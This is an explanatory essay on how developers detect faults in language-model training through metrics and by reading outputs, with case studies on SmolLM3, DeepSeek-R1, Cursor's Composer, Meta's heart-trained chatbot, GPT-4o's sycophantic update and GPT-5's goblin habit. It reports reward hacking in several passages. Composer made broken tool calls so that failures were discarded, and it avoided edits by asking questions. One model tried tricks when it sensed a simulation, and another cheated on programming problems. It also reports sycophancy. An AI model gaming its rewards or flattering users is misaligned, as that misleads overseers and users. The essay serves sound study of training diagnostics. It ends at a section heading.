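Automatic counts of suspicious text are harder to trust. Liu and colleagues found that a search for reflective phrases flagged an answer containing "check again", where the model was only describing the next step of a routine calculation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that three measures of looping mainly tracked the length of the text. One had suggested that a fine-tuned model looped 29 times less than the model it was compared with, a result the paper attributes entirely to length. Suppressing repetition lowered the starting model's score by 0.4 percentage points, which was within the noise, but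 lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 9.7 points because its repetition had been part of its reasoning.

Luo and colleagues' compression test is good at catching phrases repeated word for word, but models can get stuck in other ways. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes "doom looping", in which a model rephrases its doubts about a single fact for thousands of tokens. Because the wording keeps changing, such text would probably not compress tenfold, though a person reading it would soon notice that the argument was making no progress.

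*9 Lessons I Learned While Doing RL Post-Training for LLMs*, a practitioner's account, describes using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write code. The author inspected samples during training and found extremely long answers and switches from one language to another. The author blames noisy rewards, which led to large, erratic updates. The account includes no curves, so it is unclear whether a plot of answer length had already shown the long answers, though it almost certainly would not have shown the language switching.

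R1-Zero also sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one answer. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's successor, it measured the proportion of words in the intended language and added that proportion to the reward. In a test on a smaller model, the proportion fell gradually during training without the extra reward and stayed stable with it. Maths scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly better without the extra reward, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the mixing.

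## A second measurement disagrees: SmolLM3, DeepSeek-R1 and Cursor's Composer

DeepSeek's researchers could measure language mixing because they had already seen it in R1-Zero's answers. But developers usually track several measurements at once, and sometimes one of them shows a problem that a healthy-looking curve does not. They then learn that something is wrong before they know what to look for in the text.

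### SmolLM3 falls behind a smaller model

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes such a contradiction in pretraining, where there is no reward and the main curve is the loss. The loss is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. It falls as the predictions improve. Hugging Face was training SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens, which took 384 GPUs almost a month.

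The first faults were easy to see on the dashboard. Within hours of the launch, the number of tokens processed per second dropped sharply. The team traced this to overfull storage and then to the software that loads the data. After they replaced the loader, the loss curve became noisier, which reminded them of a bug from years before. They found that the new loader read long documents straight through, so one poor file could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the data and relaunched.

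For the next two days, the team saw no sign of a problem in the logs. But at about one trillion tokens, they compared SmolLM3's test scores with those of its predecessor, SmolLM2, at the same point in training. SmolLM2 scored higher, even though it has only 1.7 billion parameters and learned from a weaker mixture of data.

SmolLM3's own curves did not clearly show a problem. Its loss was still falling and its test scores were rising, only more slowly than the team expected. They needed the saved intermediate versions of SmolLM2 to know how fast the scores should rise. Comparing the two models' loss curves would have been unreliable, because SmolLM3 split text into tokens differently and trained on different data, and either change can shift the loss by itself.

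The team had already tested every change in architecture and data, so they suspected the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which splits a model's weight matrices between GPUs. SmolLM2 had fitted on one GPU, but SmolLM3 had to be split across two. They therefore trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice with SmolLM3's set-up, once with the split and once without. The split version had a consistently higher loss and lower test scores.

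A model's weights start as random numbers, and each GPU generates its own share of them from a starting value called a seed. The code gave both GPUs the same seed, so the two halves of the model started with correlated weights instead of independent ones. The model still learned, but less efficiently. The fix adds each GPU's index to the seed, so a seed of 42 stays 42 on one GPU and becomes 43 on the other. Hugging Face reports that the team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap.

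They then restarted the run from the beginning, discarding a trillion tokens of training that had taken a little over two days, or about 20,000 GPU-hours. They expected that continuing would have produced a model about as good as SmolLM2 with almost twice the training compute.

The paired runs show that the bug raised the loss. During the main run, however, the team couldn't compare its loss curve with one from a healthy version of the same model. Their earlier experiments at three billion parameters couldn't provide one, because they all used the split. The bug had slowed learning on both sides of every comparison, so the results still made sense.

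Later, in post-training, the same team taught SmolLM3 to hold conversations, and its test scores looked fine. But when they chatted with the model and told it to act like a pirate, it ignored them. A bug had deleted the custom instructions, including any persona, from every training example. Fixing the bug had no effect on the test scores, so studying them more carefully would not have revealed it. While developing an earlier model in the series, the team had also found by chatting with it that it answered "How are you?" with equations.

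A second measurement can expose a fault only if the fault changes its value. It must also be computed independently of the first. In OpenPipe's Connections run, the same verifier produced both the reward and the validation score, and the two rose together.

### A reward rises while coding gets worse

DeepSeek had an independent check when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero. R1 had to handle general conversation as well as maths and code, so the team trained a reward model for helpfulness. They used an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept the pairs with a clear winner. They also made sure that winning and losing answers were similar in length overall. The resulting 66,000 pairs included no reasoning problems.

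A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* charts about 700 steps of a run in which the reward rose while the model got worse at programming-contest problems from Codeforces. The reward axis runs from 3 to 5, and the axis for the share of problems solved in a single attempt runs from 28% to 36%, so that share fell by at most eight percentage points.

Codeforces was a useful check because test cases determine whether a program works, and the reward model has no influence on them. DeepSeek calls the divergence reward hacking, and says that a model that learns to exploit a reward model's biases can perform worse on complex reasoning.

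That may be right, but the paper includes no answers from the run, and another fault could produce the same two curves. The model may have become more helpful in conversation while losing coding skills that the reward did nothing to maintain. The reward model had learned only from non-reasoning questions, and it scored only the final part of each response, after the reasoning. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to judge whether late answers to ordinary questions were better than early ones.

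DeepSeek's precautions help in either case. The team used rule-based rewards for maths, code and logic, and in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning they added the preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The paper gives the reward for that stage as a sum:

Reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language-consistency reward

A plot of the sum could hide the kind of divergence that the Codeforces chart showed. If the general reward rises by 0.3 while the reasoning reward falls by 0.1, the total still rises by 0.2. Plotting the two rewards separately requires no extra calculation, because the software has already computed them.

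### Composer asks instead of editing

Cursor makes a programming tool and trains its own coding model, Composer, which reads and edits files and runs commands for the user. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains it on real users' reactions. Each cycle takes about five hours and starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software converts the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version if it doesn't perform significantly worse on a set of tests.

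Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to the user's code. A bad edit could lower the reward, but a clarifying question could not, because it contained no code to judge. Composer began to ask questions when an edit was risky, and its editing rate fell steeply.

Cursor doesn't disclose its reward formula, but a made-up one shows how the average reward could rise at the same time. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and asking a question earns 0. Suppose also that 70 of every 100 requests are routine, and 80% of Composer's edits on those are good. The other 30 are risky, and only 30% of its edits on those are good.

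| | Composer edits every time | Composer asks about risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Share of edits that are good | 65% | 80% |
| Good edits per 100 requests | 65 | 56 |
| Responses that contain an edit | 100% | 70% |

The average reward and the quality of the edits both improve, but users get fewer good edits unless they answer the questions and Composer then does the work. The editing rate shows the change because it includes the responses that the quality figure leaves out.

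In this example, Composer would stop there, since a routine edit still earns more on average than a question. But under the real reward function "the incentive never reverses", which Jackson and colleagues attribute to a quirk they don't specify. They caught the decline through monitoring and changed the function. They don't mention whether the tests before each release also showed it.

A lower editing rate can also be an improvement, because Cursor wants Composer to ask about requests that are too vague to act on and to avoid edits that nobody requested. Whoever noticed the falling rate therefore had to find out whether the questions were necessary. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests for ambiguous requests and for questions that Composer should answer without touching the code. A model that never edited anything would make no unwanted edits, so the second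 test alone would not show that it edits too rarely.

The report also describes two habits that Cursor noticed while monitoring Composer 2's training. The model left long passages of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. Counting calls to each tool would reveal the reliance on the terminal. Few developers would think in advance to measure reasoning in comments, so someone probably found that habit by reading the code.

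### Failures that disappear from the average

Composer also learned to make broken tool calls, such as a badly formed request to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer received no negative reward for those failures.

Discarding examples can raise an average even when the model hasn't improved. Suppose Composer attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 and fails 40, with rewards of 1 and −1. Its average reward is 0.2. Later it makes a broken call in 20 of the tasks it would have failed anyway. The software discards those 20, which leaves 60 successes and 20 failures. The average reward rises to 0.5 and the apparent success rate rises from 60% to 75%, but Composer still solves the same 60 tasks. A developer could detect this by calculating the success rate over all 100 tasks, or by plotting the share of examples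 that the software discards, which has gone from zero to 20%.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick and broke its calls deliberately, but ordinary training could produce the same pattern without any plan. A discarded example has no effect on the weights, so training never discourages broken calls. On a hard task, most valid calls end in failure, and each failure makes the model less likely to write a similar call in a similar situation. Because probabilities must add up to one, the alternatives become more likely, including broken calls. On easy tasks, valid calls usually succeed and become more likely, so broken calls would become more common on the tasks that the model tends to fail.

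This mechanism would be weaker under GRPO, which adjusts for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same task. That comparison is rarely possible with real users. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, explains that a simulation can make 16 or even 128 attempts at one task, but a real request produces only one. If the training method compares that attempt with attempts at other people's requests, hard tasks will usually score below average.

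Cursor now keeps the broken calls and counts them as negative examples. The company does not say in the post how it found the problem. A plot of discarded examples, a user complaint or a chance look at a transcript could each have revealed it, so the case is not evidence for one method over another.

Other kinds of exclusion carry a similar risk. ByteDance's DAPO team improved their model's maths score by leaving truncated answers out of the update. But the *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites Du and colleagues, who found that doing this made answers lengthen too quickly, as one would expect if the model is no longer penalised for running over the limit. Cursor saw no benefit from the exclusion in small experiments and kept over-long rollouts in its training data.

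### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in real-time training than in simulation, but also "harder for the model to get away with". They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and there is no check outside the benchmark. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report.

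Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, offers some support for this in Sequoia Capital's interview. He says the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks to earn a better reward. Tricks that depend on a flaw in the simulation should fail on a real user's computer. But developers can also catch tricks in simulated training. OpenPipe's team caught their models' tricks by reading the answers, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits automated monitoring with finding cheats in simulated tasks.

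The argument also depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state, that the reward "truly captures what users want". Cursor's software infers the reward from what users do, and both of Composer's tricks exploited that software. A user who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but the software discarded the example, so the annoyance could not affect training.

Cursor's live comparisons of different versions (A/B tests) may share this weakness. For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that edits lasted in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These results are encouraging if the reward was based on something other than these reactions. Otherwise, they mostly confirm that training improved what it was meant to improve. The model could also improve the first figure by avoiding risky edits, if Cursor calculates it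 as a share of edits.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta used as a training signal the hearts that people add to about one in 1,000 replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three versions earned rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

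| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The version with the highest weight had started to say goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model ended conversations early, and when a user typed gibberish it could say goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

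This version did the best of the three on users' hearts. The researchers found the repeated goodbyes by examining replies. The helpfulness score, which came from a separate model trained on experts' preferences, also fell sharply. Average reply length, which they also checked, changed by only 2%, so it would not have revealed the problem.

The main problem was probably that a heart is only a rough sign of a useful reply, not that the reward model predicted hearts poorly. Across ten earlier models, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts, and hearts increased as intended in the live test. Hearts also don't record displeasure, because a user annoyed by an early goodbye leaves no heart, as users do for 999 out of 1,000 replies.

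The goodbyes probably account for few of the extra hearts. If a "bye" raises a reply's chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, and two percentage points more replies contain one, that adds about 20 hearts per million replies, out of a total gain of about 280. Han and colleagues think the training mainly made the model's tone more cheerful. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Cursor's claim is more plausible for coding than for conversation, because programmers can see whether their code runs. It is least plausible when users enjoy the fault, as many did when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter them.

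In Meta's experiment, counting a word also revealed a change that reading had missed. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes or visible reward hacking from the version with the middle weight, yet its rate of "bye" had almost tripled. But they presumably chose to count "bye" because somebody had already noticed it in the replies, since it is an unlikely word to track in advance.

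## Good metrics and uneasy testers: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, pleased the users who tried it, as Meta's heart-trained chatbot had. Some of OpenAI's own testers were uneasy about the update, but the company released it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the company tested the update and why the tests did not prevent its release.

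### Four checks before launch

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and put that model through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations scored the model on prepared sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- In expert spot checks, known inside the company as "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model at length. They judged whether it felt helpful and respectful, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.
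- Safety evaluations mostly measured whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. A bad result could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.
- Small A/B tests gave the new model to a few users and compared it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

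*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the April update, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. In A/B tests of those, users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it each day.

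### How the reward came to favour flattery

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

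A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and a frank answer earns 0.3 more reward than a flattering one. Three changes each shift the difference by 0.12 in favour of flattery. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.18, and any two leave it ahead by 0.06. All three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06, and training begins to reinforce it. OpenAI does not name its training method, but under GRPO a small lead can be enough, because two answers in a group get advantages of +1 and −1 however narrow the gap between their rewards.

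In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the thumbs ratings and that GPT-4o easily exploited it. He also quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Thumbs ratings always come from that person, as the hearts did at Meta. The labelers who judged GPT-2's continuations in 2019 had no personal stake in the text.

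It is unclear how new the use of these ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never trained on them before. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published a few days before that post, describes thumbs ratings as part of its usual training. The new step may have been to turn them into a separate reward.

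### What the A/B test could measure

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval, so choosing the version that users liked best favoured flattery a second time. Cursor's live comparisons may have the same weakness.

An A/B test also measures only the difference between two versions, so testing HH against its predecessor, GG, could not have shown that both were unacceptable. GG, released in late March, was already sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. After the April episode, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic.

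OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *FIGS* (2026), a later test of eight newer models in conversations of several turns, found that 94% of sycophantic failures came after the first reply. That figure is high partly because most replies in a long conversation come after the first. Still, a user who rates an early answer is rating the part of the conversation where sycophantic failures are rarest.

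Averages can also hide serious effects on a few people. In a later sample of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. If all 70 went from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall satisfaction would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, and a slight improvement among everyone else would outweigh that.

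### A model that felt "slightly off"

When OpenAI was deciding whether to launch the update, its offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behavior, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

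In spot checks, however, some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI considered withholding the update based on these impressions alone, but launched it because of the positive signals from users.

Employees gave the New York Times a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, recalled the team saying that HH felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. The two accounts are compatible if the team discussed the problem informally but never recorded it as a test result. If OpenAI's account is complete, the company had no way to find out what the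 testers were sensing, but if the employees are right, the testers had already identified the problem and lacked the power to delay the launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI monitored feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

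The rollback restored GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Whether unease should block a launch

OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behavioral problems as reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative signals or rough proxy measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

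There is a good case for giving the testers' concerns more weight. Willison considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Lambert cites a remark by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is measuring the wrong thing. That was true here. The testers' opinions were also less compromised than the A/B results, because nobody had trained the model to win the testers' approval. Delaying the update also carried less risk than releasing it, since a delay would have postponed some improvements, whereas the release reached a service with 500 million weekly users.

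Testers' vague doubts are hard to act on because testers often have them about sound models too. Lambert writes that models often feel odd during development, and that a tester can struggle to work out what is wrong, or whether anything is. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to consider, most of them favourable. Many programmers also disliked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 for its odd behaviour, but he considers its problems minor.

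Suppose 10 of every 100 candidate models have a serious behavioral fault. Testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10, and also about 36 of the 90 sound ones. If every doubt blocks a launch, the company stops 8 bad releases and 36 good ones, so only 18% of the doubts are justified. The policy is worthwhile if a bad release does more than 4.5 times as much harm as delaying a good one. That may well be true for ChatGPT, but the policy would also delay 44% of all candidates, and managers under pressure to ship would soon start to discount the testers' doubts.

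A short delay to investigate would be easier to sustain than an outright veto. In April 2025, OpenAI could have given HH and GG the same few hundred messages, including some with bad plans or false beliefs, and counted how often each model endorsed those plans or beliefs. This was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Testers who could not explain their unease could have compared the two models' replies without knowing which model wrote which. If they had consistently disliked HH's replies, their unease would have been more than a passing impression, and OpenAI could have used those replies to work out what to measure.

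But a company can write a test for a specific fault only after someone has thought of that fault. A sycophancy evaluation would not have caught the odd habit of mentioning goblins that OpenAI later investigated in its GPT-5 models.

### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI did add a sycophancy evaluation. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a fixed set of messages resembling real ChatGPT traffic. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores being better. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in a random sample of replies. Sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These measurements are much better evidence than users' approval, because people can enjoy a reply that a grader marks as sycophantic.

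However, the scores are not fully independent of training, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced the reward and the test results, the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. A week after its release, OpenAI made it warmer and announced that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*). OpenAI was now using its sycophancy evaluation as part of its justification for a change in personality.

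A sycophancy score can mislead a company that looks at nothing else, because a change that reduces sycophancy can also make a model withhold deserved validation. *FIGS* tested models on 390 scenarios that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. With an ordinary system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. A prompt telling it to put accuracy first cut the sycophancy failures to 3.1%, but failures to give deserved validation rose to 15.5%. All eight models showed the same trade-off, though the rise in validation failures was not statistically significant for three of them.

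OpenAI now gives more attention to the most harmful forms of sycophancy in its launch reports. It added tests for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers both subjects using simulated users who respond to what the model writes. It has no separate section on sycophancy or on expert spot checks, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much OpenAI now relies on those checks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI introduced them in response to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities.

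OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to preview a model's behavior without releasing it to anyone. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. An automated reviewer then looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and graders count instances of the known kinds. HH's flattery was probably common enough to appear in a modest sample, and anyone comparing the old and new replies could have seen it.

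It is less certain that the automated counts would have caught it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 behaviors, including reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional dependence, but not ordinary flattery. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but some errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 10.6 cases of encouraging emotional dependence per 100,000 replies and later observed 32.1.

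In August 2026, OpenAI again faced conflicting measurements before releasing an update. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on an update to ChatGPT's models, compares the new Sol model with the model it replaced. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. An online experiment showed no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

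This time the online experiment tested for harmful replies rather than user satisfaction, so it was a more relevant check than the A/B test of HH. But such replies are rare. Williams and colleagues found 3.7 self-harm violations per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. If that rate tripled, we would expect about 0.4 violations in 10,000 replies from the old model and 1.1 in 10,000 from the new one, far too few to reveal the change. OpenAI does not report how many replies its experiment covered.

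## A verbal habit no metric was tracking: goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

*Where the goblins came from*, published by OpenAI on 29 April 2026, describes how the company's GPT-5 models started using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors, and how OpenAI traced the habit to a reward. One researcher could name the oddity in a single word, whereas, according to OpenAI, the testers who found the April 2025 update to GPT-4o slightly off never named the fault.

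### From a hunch to a count

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to investigate the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the investigators to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, since the launch.

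OpenAI did not find the 175% rise especially alarming at the time, which is understandable because the word could still have been rare. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, but if the old model had used "goblin" in 20 of every 100,000 replies, the new one would have used it in 55, which is less than 0.1%.

The count was still good evidence that the researcher was right. A few encounters with an odd word could have been chance, but the investigators checked the hunch against ChatGPT's wider traffic. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, using one sample to discover a pattern and another to test it.

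The share of responses containing a word is a different measure from the number of times it occurs per thousand words, and OpenAI does not specify which measure rose by 175%. A raw total would also rise if replies became longer or more people used ChatGPT. But either change would have raised the totals for "goblin" and "gremlin" by about the same proportion, so neither can explain why one rose so much more than the other.

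A count of a word also includes its legitimate uses, such as "goblin" in an answer about a fantasy game. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that people judge whether each use was warranted. When OpenAI later widened its search, it classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as further tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Two thirds of the goblins in one setting

OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a March 2026 Hacker News post by the user pants2, reported three mentions of goblins in four messages, including the phrase "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". The user said the habit appeared in over half of all conversations and told other readers to search their own chat histories. One person's chats are a poor basis for an overall rate, but the advice was sound, since readers could check whether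 the word was common in their own chats.

OpenAI analysed its traffic again and found that the word was concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The Nerdy system prompt began by calling the model "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

Suppose 100,000 responses contained 300 goblin mentions. The 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain about 200 of them, or 8 per 100 responses. The other 97,500 would contain about 100, or roughly 0.1 per 100. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere, and this ratio is the same whatever the total number of mentions.

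OpenAI reasoned that if the model had just picked up an internet trend, the goblins would have been spread more evenly. But the concentration alone did not show that training had caused the habit. The Nerdy prompt told the model to use language playfully, which might have produced a few goblins even if no reward had favoured them. OpenAI accepts that the prompt explained part of the habit, but it also suspected training because goblins seemed to become more common from one release to the next.

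### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to help them examine outputs from reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that did not, to see which rewards were higher for outputs with those words.

Comparing answers to the same task is important. If tasks about fantasy games produced most of the goblin mentions and also earned high scores, a comparison across all tasks would make the mentions look well rewarded even if they had no effect on the reward.

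In an invented example, the model gives eight answers to a request to explain inflation, and three of them mention goblins. Those three average 0.8 on the Nerdy reward and the other five average 0.6, an uplift of 0.2. Both groups average 0.7 on a reward for accuracy, so its uplift is zero. The Nerdy reward is the one to investigate, because training reinforces higher-scoring answers, including their mentions of goblins.

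The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score outputs with the creature words higher than outputs without them.

OpenAI does not publish the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the reward had not favored goblins and each dataset were a coin toss, at least 16 of 21 would show a positive uplift about 1.3% of the time. Luck is an unlikely explanation because the traffic figures had already pointed to Nerdy. The result would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had checked dozens of rewards, since one of them might well have reached it by chance.

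It is less certain that the reward favoured the creatures themselves. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the answers, but it does not report doing so. Either way, if goblins appear mostly in the answers that score best, the model learns to mention goblins more often.

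A controlled experiment supports the idea that models learn a reward's bias towards particular wording. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added such a bias to a reward and trained a small model with GRPO on two datasets. On both, after a certain point, the biased reward kept rising while a version without the bias stalled or fell. The researchers could plot the unbiased version because they had added the bias themselves, whereas OpenAI had no such curve because it did not know its reward was biased.

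### How the goblins spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from other responses. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked mention rates over training with and without the prompt. As mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

If the Nerdy rate tripled from 2% to 6%, for example, the rate elsewhere might also have tripled, from 0.03% to 0.09%, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. Showing that a habit is growing everywhere therefore requires measurements over time, because a breakdown of traffic at a single moment shows only where the habit is most common.

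OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. The LessWrong commentary *the goblins are the paperclips* treats this as confirmation from a leading developer that a narrow reward can affect behavior where the reward does not apply, which it says researchers had previously shown mostly in toy settings. The parallel rise fits with the habit having transferred, but another influence on both settings could also have produced it. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would be the cleanest test, but OpenAI does not report having done this.

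The company also describes a loop that could carry the habit from one stage of training to another. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the favoured answers contain goblins, so goblins appear in more rollouts. Developers then reuse some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage of post-training. The model trained on them is more likely to mention goblins, and its own rollouts can supply the next set of examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

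In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, under various system prompts, including the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In one comparison, they varied whether the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. The figures are the share of replies that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three training prompts.

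| Goblin training | Replies under the training prompt | Replies under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under a particular system prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First with no system prompt, then under a particular one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The habit stayed almost entirely within the prompt used in training unless the model had first learned it in the default setting. Training in the default setting alone produced a rate of 46.4% under other prompts, and later training under a particular prompt raised that rate by about 22 percentage points. If something similar happened at OpenAI, goblins in general fine-tuning data would have added a few goblins directly and also made it easier for any later Nerdy training to affect the other settings.

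These experiments used imitation, whereas the goblin habit began with a reward. Zhao and colleagues did test reinforcement learning on a different behavior, cheating on programming problems. They trained a model under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer, and it learned to cheat in about 50% of its answers. It also cheated 42% of the time with no system prompt and 54% of the time under a prompt that told it not to. A behavior learned by reward can therefore spread beyond the prompt used in training, even without fine-tuning data that contains the behavior, at least when the prompt is fairly ordinary.

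### GPT-5.5 had already started training

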